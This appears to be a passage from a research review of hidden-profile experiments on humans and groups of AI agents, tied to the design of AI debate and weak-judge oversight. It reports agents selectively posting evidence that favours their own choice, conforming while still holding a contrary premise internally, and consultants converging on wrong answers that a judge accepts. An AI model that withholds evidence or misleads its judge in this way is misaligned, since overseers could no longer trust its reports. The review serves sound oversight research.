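Repetition raised B by about ten points and lowered C by about the same amount. A warning that some attributes might be repeated, and that participants should ignore the repetitions in their evaluation, did not significantly reduce the effect.

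In that experiment, a different voice repeated the fact each time, so listeners could have taken the repetitions for corroboration. In the next one, the same speaker repeated the fact, which adds no evidence. Listeners now rated D highest, but the repetition effect was about as strong as before. Fiedler and colleagues call this failure metacognitive myopia, meaning people learn from the information in front of them without correcting for how it reached them.

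A more specific warning worked better. In the third experiment, some participants learned that the speakers had an interest in the outcome. One speaker wanted B as a study partner, another didn't want to compete with C for a parking space, and a third expected D to get in the way in the bathroom every morning. A score for how closely the ratings followed the repetitions fell from 28.3 to 9.6. These participants knew which way each speaker was pushing, and therefore which way to adjust. But their memories were as lopsided as everyone else's. They recalled 11 per cent of the repeated facts and 5 per cent of the others.

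Repetition does not always have this much effect. The three lists in Faulmüller and colleagues' second experiment also repeated the shared facts. A reader who counted every copy and subtracted defects from merits would give B +12 and A zero, whereas the true scores were zero for B and +6 for A. Yet 78 per cent of those who read all three lists before choosing picked A. They had written lists and as much time as they wanted, while Fiedler and colleagues' participants heard a recording, which may explain much of the difference.

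### The common knowledge effect

A shared fact can also influence a group without anyone mentioning it, because it has already shaped every member's opinion. In *The Common Knowledge Effect*, Gigone and Hastie (1993) proposed that a fact's influence on a group's judgement depends directly on how many members held it before the discussion. In their study, members of three-person groups read short descriptions of students, judged each student's grade alone, and then agreed on a group judgement.

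Repeated judgements of this kind make it possible to estimate the influence of each fact by regression. Suppose that knowing about a student's good attendance leads a member to raise their estimate by *w* points, and that the group simply averages its members' estimates. If *n* of the three members know about the attendance, the group's estimate rises by

(*n*/3) × *w*.

If *w* is 6 and a group of three averages its members' initial judgements, the fact moves the group's judgement by six points when everyone knows it but by only two when one person does. If the group pools its information and judges the case afresh, the fact moves its judgement by six points either way. A regression of the group's judgements on the facts can distinguish averaging from pooling. Adding the members' average initial judgement to the regression then tests whether discussion did more than average their views. If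 it didn't, the facts should not improve the prediction further.

Gigone and Hastie found the common knowledge effect, and shared facts influenced group decisions mainly through the opinions members brought with them. Faulmüller and colleagues note that these groups failed to use unshared facts even when they had pooled enough of them. Averaging members' opinions gives shared facts too much weight, as adding up their scores did in the A/B example.

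This seems to conflict with Winquist and Larson's finding that only the amount of unshared information discussed affected the quality of decisions. The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. Three people deciding which of two professors was nominated for an award can't settle on an answer in between, as they could with a grade, so they have more reason to look at the evidence.

### A judge who only reads the transcript

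Many participants in these experiments were in much the same position as a debate judge. They read or heard what others had supposedly said and then decided alone. The results therefore apply to human judges more directly than most research on groups does. They are only predictions for AI judges, because explanations based on human attention and memory may not apply to AI.

The effect of a judge's initial preference should depend on when it forms. The judges in Michael and colleagues' debates mostly started close to 50 per cent, so they resemble the people who read all three lists before choosing more than those who had already chosen. But if a judge leans one way after the first round, that may affect how they read the later rounds. A judge who begins with the shared facts of a hidden profile leans the wrong way from the start. Even with a neutral judge, the layout of the transcript probably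 matters. Voigtlaender, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2009), in *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, found that individuals were more likely to identify the best and worst options if they listed and organised all the information about each one.

If confirmation matters to judges as it did to the students, they will probably be too sceptical of a fact that only one debater knows, particularly when it contradicts their current view, because the opponent can't confirm it and has no incentive to. Judges will probably give a lot of weight to an opponent's admission that an awkward fact is true, and a quotation checked against the source could have some of the same effect. Mutual enhancement predicts that a debater will seem more competent when it states things the judge already knows, which rewards it for using its limited space on facts the judge doesn't need.

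Repetition should affect even a judge who takes no part in the discussion, though less if the judge can reread the text and ignore repeated points. Judges also know that both debaters want to win. Knowing this is closer to the warning about the flatmates' interests than to the general warning, so judges may correct for some of the repetition.

The common knowledge effect should be weakest for a single judge who starts with no relevant facts, since there are no other members' opinions to average. Assigning sides also helps, because the judge then can't infer what a debater believes from the side it argues. The effect could return if the judge averages the debaters' honest probabilities, or if several judges who all know the same background facts vote.

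## What AI agents do when each holds a different clue

Groups of AI agents also do badly when the facts that matter are divided among them. Most of the evidence comes from HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks on which Li and colleagues tested 15 language models. When each agent in a group held a different private fact, 30.1 per cent of the final answers were correct, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts.

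### Building the tasks

*Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), an earlier paper from the same project, tested six models on only nine tasks. Three were new evacuation scenarios and six were adapted from experiments on people. In the evacuation scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose correctly only 43 per cent of the time even when it had every fact, so a group's failure there could have come from poor reasoning as easily as from poor sharing of facts.

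For the larger benchmark, a language model wrote new tasks following a set of rules. Each task needed at least three options, shared facts that favoured a decoy, and one private fact per participant. The decoy had to look best to anyone who knew the shared facts and only one private fact, and the right answer had to be uncertain if any private fact was missing. The researchers tested 200 of these tasks on GPT-4.1 and kept the 57 that agents working alone got right at least 80 per cent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 per cent of the time with only their own share.

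This filter makes a group's failure easier to interpret, but it kept only tasks on which GPT-4.1 scored low before discussion and high with full information. Because the filter selected for those two scores, only GPT-4.1's score after discussion is informative.

In each session, the agents read their facts in random order, vote, talk and vote again. Nobody tells them that their facts differ, and the instructions limit each message to one or two sentences.

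### Four clues about an evacuation

In one scenario, four AI agents play leaders of a mountain village who must choose where to evacuate before heavy rain returns. West City is across a bridge and has hotels with supplies. East Town is through a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has a school with little privacy. A mudslide has blocked the road there, and elderly people and children may need help on the walking trails. All four agents know these facts, which make North Hill look like the worst choice.

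One agent knows about the high river and another about the dam, and together these facts rule out West City. The third agent knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that its crew reported a fire blocking all traffic. Those two facts rule out East Town, so the villagers should walk to North Hill. If any of the four facts stays private, the group can't rule out both wrong options.

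A group can therefore share most of its facts and still usually fail. If each of the four private facts comes up independently 74 per cent of the time, the group hears all of them only 30 per cent of the time, so even with perfect reasoning it would score no better than the HiddenBench average. To succeed 97 per cent of the time, it would need each fact to come up more than 99 per cent of the time.

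In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4.1 groups did especially badly on this scenario. Their accuracy went from zero before discussion to 3 per cent after 15 rounds, compared with a rise from 3 to 57 per cent in the scenario where East Town was the right answer. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents avoided North Hill because the scenario mentioned elderly people and children, which made recommending a difficult walk seem inconsiderate.

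Each agent had ten facts in this scenario. If every message had mentioned one at random, an agent's private fact would have come up within 15 rounds 79 per cent of the time, and all four private facts would have come up in 40 per cent of groups. The actual result was much worse. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4.1 could fail even when given every fact, but it suggests that the number of messages was not the main constraint.

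### The human comparison

Li and colleagues also gave evacuation scenarios to 96 people in groups of four. Participants chatted online for 15 minutes and earned a dollar for a correct answer, plus another if everyone in the group was correct. In the 2026 version of the paper, 12.5 per cent chose correctly before discussion and 38.5 per cent afterwards, while people with full information were right 60.4 per cent of the time. The 2025 version reported a slight fall, from 19.8 to 15.6 per cent. The later version includes sessions from August 2025.

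In the later figures, people who discussed facts scattered among them did about 64 per cent as well as people who had all the facts, compared with 37 per cent for AI agents across the whole benchmark. The figures come from different sets of tasks, so they don't prove that people do better, but they provide no evidence that AI agents do.

### Changing the discussion

Li and colleagues then changed one feature of the discussion at a time to see what would help. Longer discussions did not solve the problem, and larger groups did worse.

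They also tried five prompts, ranging from a very cooperative one that told agents to aim for consensus to a very hostile one that told them to oppose every claim. In the 2025 version, individual accuracy rose from 18 per cent under the most cooperative prompt to 34 per cent under the most hostile. But none of the groups given the most hostile prompt reached a correct majority, compared with 20 per cent of groups under a milder prompt. A debate with a separate judge doesn't need its participants to agree, so it might benefit from the hostility without this drawback.

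Other changes had larger effects:

| Change to the discussion | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A secretary summarises the discussion | 10.0% |
| None (comparison for the dissenting agent) | 23.3% |
| Agents know that their information differs | 36.7% |
| Agents are under instructions to share everything | 46.7% |
| One agent dissents | 49.2% |
| Every agent must disclose its information in round one | 96.7% |

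An agent that assumes everyone has the same facts has little reason to state them. But agents that knew their information differed were still wrong most of the time, so this assumption can't be the whole explanation. Groups told to share everything were also wrong more often than right. The two-sentence limit on messages may have contributed, since an agent with several facts can't fit them all in. The secretary's poor result is less surprising, because a summary can only include what somebody has already said, and it may leave out a fact that was mentioned only once.

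Forcing the agents to share their private facts nearly solved the tasks. The model was the same, so the agents were evidently able to understand these facts, combine them and change their votes. If their main fault had been in weighing the evidence, accuracy should have stayed low even after they shared every fact. Most of Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's human readers, by contrast, kept a wrong preference even after seeing all the facts. On these tasks, the AI groups seem to have failed mainly because the agents didn't share what they knew.

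### Doubts about the diagnosis

These ablation experiments used only GPT-4.1 and three tasks. GPT-4.1 also filtered the benchmark, which kept only tasks the model could solve when given all the facts. That removed most of the tasks on which it would have reasoned badly, so HiddenBench is a poor place to look for failures of reasoning. The 96.7 per cent is good evidence that, on tasks that are easy once the facts are shared, the obstacle was getting those facts into the discussion. It doesn't measure how often real questions are that easy once the facts are shared.

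Forced disclosure also changed when the agents heard the facts, moving them to the first round, before the group had begun to settle on an answer. Human evidence on early preferences suggests that the same facts might have had less effect in round ten. Forcing disclosure only at the end of the discussion would help separate the effect of sharing the facts from the effect of sharing them early.

### Newer models

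The models in HiddenBench date from 2025 or earlier, but the problem has persisted in at least some newer ones. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, report results for 12 models on the same benchmark, including these:

| Model | Scattered facts, before discussion | Scattered facts, after discussion | All facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15.9% | 18.5% | 35.9% |
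| Qwen3-8B | 6.2% | 14.9% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.8% | 28.2% | 82.6% |
| Mistral-24B | 7.2% | 46.7% | 90.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 9.2% | 38.4% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 7.7% | 43.1% | 95.4% |

The three Qwen models differ mainly in size. From the smallest to the largest, accuracy with all the facts rose by 47 percentage points, but accuracy after discussing scattered facts rose by only ten. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a 2026 model, was nearly perfect with all the facts but failed more than half the time when it had to collect them through discussion, slightly worse than the older Mistral model. All of these groups spoke in a fixed order. When a controller instead chose the next speaker and what to ask for, average accuracy across the 12 models rose from 26 to 83 per cent.

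More recent models did much better when they had an explicit way to share. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the 65 tasks on nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They told each agent that it had a private fact and that the answer might depend on information it lacked. In every round, an agent could post one private fact to a board that everyone could read from then on. HiddenBench gives each agent only one such fact, so a single post could reveal all its private information. Discussion then greatly improved accuracy. This fits the diagnosis that agents fail to bring out their private facts, but it doesn't show whether the same models would volunteer them in an ordinary conversation.

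Their own hidden-profile task was harder to solve by posting one fact. Five agents on a hiring panel had to choose the candidate with more positive findings. The shared briefing contained three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. In the basic case, each agent also privately held one finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so each saw a count of 4 to 3 for the weaker candidate. Pooling all the findings would give 11 to 8 for the stronger candidate. But if every agent posts only the finding that supports its current choice, the public count becomes 8 to 1 for the weaker candidate, which is more misleading than the 3 to 1 count the group would have if no one posted.

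The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, showed this bias. They tended to post evidence for their own choice and hold back evidence for the correct one, even though nobody had assigned them a side. Mansuri and colleagues measured how often the posted evidence was enough to settle the question, and how often the group answered correctly when it was. A group's accuracy was roughly the product of the two rates. Reasoning models were better at reaching the correct answer once enough evidence had been posted, but the much older GPT-4o-mini posted enough evidence more often and gained more from discussion overall.

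Switching reasoning off, or down to the lowest available setting, increased the gain from discussion in all six models where the researchers tried it. They attribute this mainly to reasoning agents adopting the majority's answer, so it isn't direct evidence about whether agents share their private clues. Still, it suggests that better individual reasoning may not make groups better at pooling what they know.

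### Separating scattered facts from discussion

The headline comparison in HiddenBench changes two things at once by splitting the facts among the agents and letting them talk. If talking improves reasoning, the comparison understates the harm done by splitting the facts. In the 2025 experiments, for example, discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 43 to 69 per cent when every agent had full information.

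In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparison, a group that has all the facts and also discusses them. In one task, three agents divided up a list of jobs. Each could see its own resources but only part of the common supply. The table gives their scores without outside tools, as a percentage of the best possible result, with zero for a plan that wouldn't work. The last column is the difference between the two groups.

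| Model | One agent, all facts | Group, scattered facts | Group, all facts | Cost of scattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 91.7 | 80.3 | 95.5 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 53.5 | 87.8 | 34.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 58.5 | 60.1 | 79.5 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40.5 | 49.7 | 55.0 | 5.3 |

With GLM-4.7, a group whose agents each held different facts scored 19 points lower than a group whose agents all had every fact. Comparing the first group only with a single agent that had every fact hides this loss, because the two scored about the same. Discussion had helped the agents in the group correct their mistakes, which made up for the information they didn't share.

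Splitting information between agents can also lower scores only slightly. In a task where two agents planned a menu, each held a different part of the numerical data on ingredients and guests' preferences. GPT-5.1 scored 95.6, against 96.7 for a single agent with all the data. When the agents instead received partial descriptions of the preferences in words, the pair's score fell to 56.0, while the single agent scored 90.7, possibly because it is easier to see which numbers a partner needs than which parts of a description matter. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' internal reasoning, so the results may understate what these models can do. The tasks were easier than hidden profiles in one respect, because no shared facts pointed agents towards a wrong answer.

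### Facts inside documents

HiddenBench agents get short lists of facts, but a debater may have to find the important sentence in a contract. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built tasks from real legal, financial, medical and software documents. For each task, they identified a set of facts that together support the right decision, but not if any one is missing. They tested eight models in three conditions. Success was 22.9 percentage points lower when the facts were divided among several agents than when one agent had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find their facts in the source material. So agents must recognise which part of a document matters as well as be willing to share it.

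On 53 legal problems, raising the message limit from 32 to 128 tokens increased GPT-5.5's success rate from 55.3 to 78.6 per cent, with no further gain at 256. This makes it more likely that short messages held back the groups in HiddenBench.

A badly chosen question could also keep facts hidden. In some versions of the financial problems, one participant held all but one of the necessary facts. Groups given these versions did 31.4 points worse when a coordinator chose and questioned the speakers than when participants took turns, even though almost every participant with a necessary fact spoke. The difference was 17.8 points when the facts were spread evenly. The coordinator often asked for only part of what the participant knew, and the extra loss disappeared when a plain invitation to contribute replaced the question.

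Some TeamGym results are hard to explain only by whether participants shared their evidence. In 44 tax problems, a separate model read everything the participants had written and made the decision, much as a debate judge would. Some participants had other source material but none of the necessary facts. Park and colleagues kept every message fixed and asked for a new decision with and without these participants' messages. The success rate was 21.2 per cent with those messages and 68.9 per cent without them. The useful evidence was in the transcript both times, so the extra messages must have prevented the model from using it properly. The experiment doesn't show whether they did so by contradicting the evidence, distracting from it or making the transcript longer.

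Weaker decision-makers also needed more help combining the facts. When Qwen3 models both discussed and decided, adding a correct inference drawn from the available facts raised success by 15 to 18 points. When GPT-5.5 decided, the same addition raised it by 6 to 8 points. A weak judge may therefore need the debaters to state the facts and explain how they fit together.

*Silo-Bench* (2026) attributes failure even more to reasoning. In its 1,620 experiments, agents actively exchanged information but failed to integrate it. This is nearly the opposite of the HiddenBench diagnosis, but both can be right because HiddenBench largely filtered out tasks that were hard to reason about, leaving failure to share information as the main possible problem. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) connects the two problems, arguing that agents need to recognise their own uncertainty and interpret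 other agents' uncertainty to combine private information reliably.

Even a correctly reported fact may count for less because only one agent had it. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) studied groups of four AI agents and found that the model making the decision gave more weight to facts labeled as held by more members. This resembles the common knowledge effect in people, but here the label alone was enough. A protocol that forces agents to disclose their private facts might therefore work better if it doesn't mark them as private.

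## What agreement among AI agents tells a judge

A judge who can't check an answer may trust it more if several agents agree on it. Whether that extra trust is justified depends on how the agents came to agree. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of three agents is right 70 per cent of the time. If they answer independently, an answer that all three give is right 93 per cent of the time. If two of them copy the third, they always agree, but their answer is right only 70 per cent of the time.

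AI agents tend to make the same mistakes even before they talk. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models overlap more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Discussion can make agents even less independent, so it helps only if it adds enough new reasoning or information to make up for that.

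### Discussion compared with voting

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested whether discussion adds anything to a simple vote. They gave seven benchmarks, on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense, to groups of five copies of a small language model. They compared a vote on the agents' first answers with votes after a fixed number of rounds of discussion, whether or not the agents had agreed by then. These are the average scores when every agent could see all the others' answers:

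| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Discussion did slightly better than voting on some benchmarks, including the medical questions, but it could also lower scores sharply. On arithmetic, Qwen's score fell from 99 per cent to 76 per cent after two rounds of discussion, below the 81 per cent of a single agent. On the two benchmarks used to test a larger Qwen model, voting and the best form of discussion scored almost the same.

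To explain these results, Choi and colleagues use a model in which agents learn only how many others chose each answer. Suppose each of five agents starts with a tally of three for the right answer and two for the wrong one, which gives it a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly. After everyone answers, each agent adds the five answers to its tally. On average three of them are right, so the tally becomes six to four, which is still 60 per cent. A group that gives four right answers moves up to 70 per cent and a group that gives one falls to 40, but over many groups the gains and losses cancel out. The chance of a correct answer is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value.

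In this example, a vote on the first answers is right 68 per cent of the time. A vote after one round of discussion is right 67 per cent of the time, because the same chance results from the first round now affect all five agents.

The model leaves out the reasons that agents give for their answers, and several later papers argue that these can make a difference. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows that beliefs can drift towards the truth if agents criticise what they read and their criticism tends to favour the right answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gets a similar result if agents are more confident when they are right. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, break down the gain from discussion over voting as

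*h* × *r* + *n* × *i* − *v* × *l*.

Here *h* is the share of questions on which at least one agent starts with the right answer but the vote is wrong, and *r* is the fraction of those that discussion corrects. On a further share, *n*, no agent starts with the right answer, and *i* is the fraction of those on which the agents find it through discussion. The vote is right on the remaining share, *v*, and *l* is the fraction of those on which discussion changes the answer to a wrong one.

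In their own tests with Qwen3-4B, a newer small model, ordinary discussion averaged 74.8 per cent across eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6 per cent for a vote of 20 separate answers. Most of the difference came from one set of 60 questions, so the result is weak evidence that discussion is better in general.

Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough vote will almost always find the right answer if that is the answer each agent is most likely to give. In a hidden profile, agents are most likely to give the wrong answer, so adding voters makes the group more likely to be wrong. If nobody starts with the right answer, *h* and *v* are both zero and the whole gain has to come from *n* × *i*, so the answer has to emerge during the discussion. On HiddenBench, discussion raised accuracy above that of the agents' first votes, presumably because some messages contained new facts.

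Choi and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost when agents abandon correct answers. They ran an idealised discussion in which any agent that gave the right answer kept it from then on. After five rounds, this raised the Qwen groups' average from 70.8 to 82.9 per cent, but running such a discussion requires knowing the answers in advance. A realistic substitute, in which agents sometimes switched to the previous round's majority answer, reached 75.8 per cent, slightly below a vote without discussion.

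### Persuasion and yielding

An agent that changes its answer after a discussion may have found a good argument in it, may just have gone along with the others, or may have changed its answer for reasons unrelated to them. To separate these possibilities, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions. Where the copies disagreed, each one answered again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing only the others' answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning.

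About 37 per cent of answers changed when the agent reconsidered alone, so counting changed answers greatly overstates the influence of discussion. Among the agents that kept their answers when alone, 29 per cent switched to another agent's answer after seeing only the other agents' answers, without the reasoning. A smaller group switched only when they also saw the reasoning.

| What it took to change the answer | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
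|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| Seeing others' answers | 960 | 31% | 36% | 33% |
| Seeing others' reasoning | 487 | 34% | 30% | 36% |

Agents that responded only to reasoning introduced slightly more errors than they corrected, although one might expect them to have improved the most. The comparison is not quite fair, because the agents that are hardest to move are more often right to begin with and so have more right answers to lose. The results were better when Hao and colleagues allowed for how many peers supported an agent's first answer. After seeing others' answers, wrong agents moved to an available right answer 33 per cent of the time, while right agents moved to a wrong one 24 per cent of the time.

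Even so, exchanging reasons didn't make the groups more accurate. A majority vote scored 77.35 per cent whether the agents had read one another's reasoning or reconsidered alone. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected 107 group answers, made another 107 wrong, and took 57 per cent more text. Telling the agents to think independently didn't help either, because it discouraged good changes as well as bad ones.

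An agent's accuracy depended heavily on how many of its peers were right. In an experiment where the researchers chose the answers of an agent's four peers, the agent was right 5.6 per cent of the time when no peer was right, 14 per cent when one was, 61 per cent when two were and 89 per cent when three were. In a hidden profile, it may well be that only one agent works out the answer from a private fact, which puts the group close to the 14 per cent case.

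Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, used a similar control with three smaller models. They interrupted agents that were about to change their answers and made them answer before writing any reasoning. In Qwen3.5-9B, 65 per cent of the changes that followed discussion already appeared in these early answers, compared with 22 per cent of the changes agents made when reconsidering alone. Much of the reasoning an agent writes after reading its peers may therefore justify a choice it has already made, which makes the transcript a poor guide to why it changed its answer.

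Discussion also raised the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with reconsidering alone. In debates of up to twelve rounds, the three agents became equivalent to little more than one independent voter. A common approximation for the number of independent voters that three voters are equivalent to is 3/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between whether one voter is right and whether another is. The formula gives three when ρ is zero, 1.5 when ρ is one-half, and one when the voters are always right or wrong together.

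### Agents that still represent their old premise

An agent may also join the majority while still representing the facts behind its earlier answer. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) looked for this inside four models, using statements that take two steps to complete, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. The model has to work out that the country is Spain before it can answer Madrid, but nobody in the conversation mentions Spain. After the agent answered correctly, three scripted agents insisted on the same wrong answer, such as Rome.

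The researchers examined the agent's internal activations just as it began its second answer. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words a model is disposed to produce, to check whether the unspoken premise, Spain in this case, ranked among the top 100 entries in a vocabulary of more than 128,000. For agents that gave in, the table reports how much more often the agent's own premise ranked this high than an unrelated one did. A score of 0 means no difference, and 1 is the maximum. The researchers repeated the test with the agent's first answer hidden from it, in case the agent was inferring the premise from that answer.

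| Model | Gave in | Premise score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise score, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

With the first answer hidden, all four models still represented their original premise in a substantial share of the cases where they stated the majority's answer. This doesn't prove that they believed the premise. Ni and Zou tested whether the premise could still affect the answer by strengthening it in the models' activations. At the most effective strength, this restored the original answer in 41 per cent of trials with Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8 per cent when they strengthened an unrelated premise. The effect was weaker in the larger Qwen model and absent in the other two models.

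When copies of each model debated freely, a majority vote of their stated answers after one round was at least as accurate as a majority vote of the answers inferred from their activations. A judge should probably ask agents what they know as well as what they now answer, because an agent that has joined the majority may still know a fact that counts against the majority's answer. However, the premises in this experiment were general knowledge rather than private clues.

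### When a minority should overrule the vote

If agents still disagree after a discussion, a judge can side with the majority or look for a reason to overrule it. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice with three models from different companies, which answered 1,754 questions and then debated for two rounds. They still split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of these, about a quarter. A judge who could spot all 175 cases would raise accuracy from 74.3 to 84.3 per cent.

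GPT-4o was a poor judge of when to overrule the majority. After reading the full debates, it did so correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times, which left accuracy 1.4 points lower than if it had never intervened. It had some ability to recognise a correct minority, since 43 per cent of its interventions were right, compared with 25.5 per cent if it had chosen splits at random, but more than half had to be right to improve accuracy.

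He and colleagues did better with a small statistical classifier that overruled the majority much less often. It used 22 features of each debate, such as how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning, whether the minority offered new arguments, and GPT-4o's ratings of the reasoning. It made 39 correct interventions and 9 wrong ones, for a gain of 1.7 points. That figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers set a threshold for each benchmark using the same questions they used to measure the gain. The classifier was right in all 11 of its interventions on school mathematics but only 3 of 5 on commonsense questions, perhaps because arithmetic mistakes show more clearly in a debate.

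These results are discouraging for a judge in a hidden-profile task, who would often have to side with one agent against the rest. The classifier doesn't help if no agent mentions the private fact and they all agree, because it applies only to questions on which they disagree.

### Resolving a disagreement

The evidence so far mostly concerns agents that see one another's answers and try again. The disagreement resolution protocol that Jiang and colleagues developed asks for more. Two models act as consultants to a weaker judge, and they have to find out why they disagree:

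1. Each consultant answers the question separately and explains its reasoning. The protocol is for questions on which their answers differ.
2. Each reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists every concrete conflict between them, and decides who has the stronger argument on each. The aim is to find the crux, meaning the disputed premise, step or smaller question on which the disagreement depends.
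3. Each updates its confidence, keeps its own answer or adopts the other's, and writes out its reasoning again.
4. They repeat this for up to five turns, but stop as soon as they agree.
5. The judge reads their final positions. It can accept or reject an agreed answer, or choose a side if they still disagree.

In one puzzle, the player has to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and identify an intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6, which is 3 + 3, but the only calculation it could offer for 24 was 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a seven. It is easy to check whether a calculation uses all four numbers, and an honest consultant that noticed the problem could drop its answer. In a standard debate, GPT-4o had to keep defending 6 for five rounds.

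The main argument for seeking agreement is that the consultants, if they are honest and know more than the judge, are better placed to check each other's work. Standard debate leaves every dispute to the judge, the participant least able to settle it, and doesn't let a debater concede even when it can see that it is wrong.

Jiang and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. Let *q* be the chance that the judge picks the right side when two consultants disagree. They assume that *q* approaches one-half as the judge becomes weaker, so a very weak judge does little better in a standard debate than by tossing a coin. In disagreement resolution, the judge's accuracy is approximately

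P(both end up right) + P(they still disagree) × *q*.

If *q* is the same in both protocols, disagreement resolution does better whenever the share of correct agreements is greater than *q*. With the weakest judges, it does better as long as the consultants are right in more than half of the cases where they agree.

The theorem guarantees this if the consultants are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. The proof uses β, the average squared gap between a consultant's stated probability of being right and the outcome, counted as 1 if it chose correctly and 0 if it didn't. Both consultants end up right with probability at least 1 − 8β, which exceeds one-half only if β is below 0.0625. But the experiments recorded confidence only as low, medium or high, which the researchers converted to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The smallest possible gap on that scale is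 0.25, which is 0.0625 when squared, so β could never be below 0.0625. The guarantee therefore can't explain the experimental results.

The experiments used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines, and Humanity's Last Exam, a test meant to be hard for the best models. Two pairs of models acted as consultants, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. These were the average scores:

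| Who decided, and how | Correct |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Weaker consultant alone | 35.4% |
| Judge, after standard debate | 49.2% |
| Judge, after reading two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Judge, after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat standard debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, consultants and benchmark. Exactly one consultant was right at the start of each question, so picking one at random would have scored 50 per cent, about the same as debate. Always following the stronger consultant would have scored slightly higher than disagreement resolution, so the weaker consultant may simply have been deferring to the stronger one.

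Jiang and colleagues tested this by selecting questions so that each consultant was right about half the time, which meant that following either one would score about 50 per cent. Across the 12 combinations, disagreement resolution averaged about 59 per cent and standard debate about 42 per cent, so the consultants were evidently doing more than deferring to the better model. This is probably the best evidence for the protocol. On the balanced questions from Humanity's Last Exam, disagreement resolution beat debate in three of the four combinations, but it scored only 34 to 52 per cent. Following either consultant would have done about as well or better.

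Stronger judges gained less from disagreement resolution. With the GPT-4o and Claude pair, it was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges on each benchmark, but about 3 points worse for the other judges. A judge who can follow an argument may learn something from a debate that a weaker judge misses.

### The agreement trap

Jiang and colleagues use the term "agreement trap" for cases where one consultant starts with the right answer but both settle on the wrong one. In their main experiments, at least one consultant started with the right answer in every exchange, and at least 96 per cent of exchanges ended in agreement. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was allowed to reject an agreed answer but accepted it in 605 of 607 cases. Disagreement resolution led to errors on more than a third of the questions, and nearly all of these must therefore have been agreement traps.

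The consultants' confidence would not have helped the judge much in spotting wrong answers, because their calibration scores imply that they were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. GPT-4o was especially easy to sway and switched sides in 86 per cent of its turns. Together with Claude it averaged 56.5 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent for Claude alone.

A cooperative tone may make the problem worse. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that agents with more positive relationships to one another more often went from disagreement to a unanimous wrong answer. Disagreement resolution requires each consultant to list the conflicts before changing its position, but nobody seems to have tested whether this offsets the pressure to agree.

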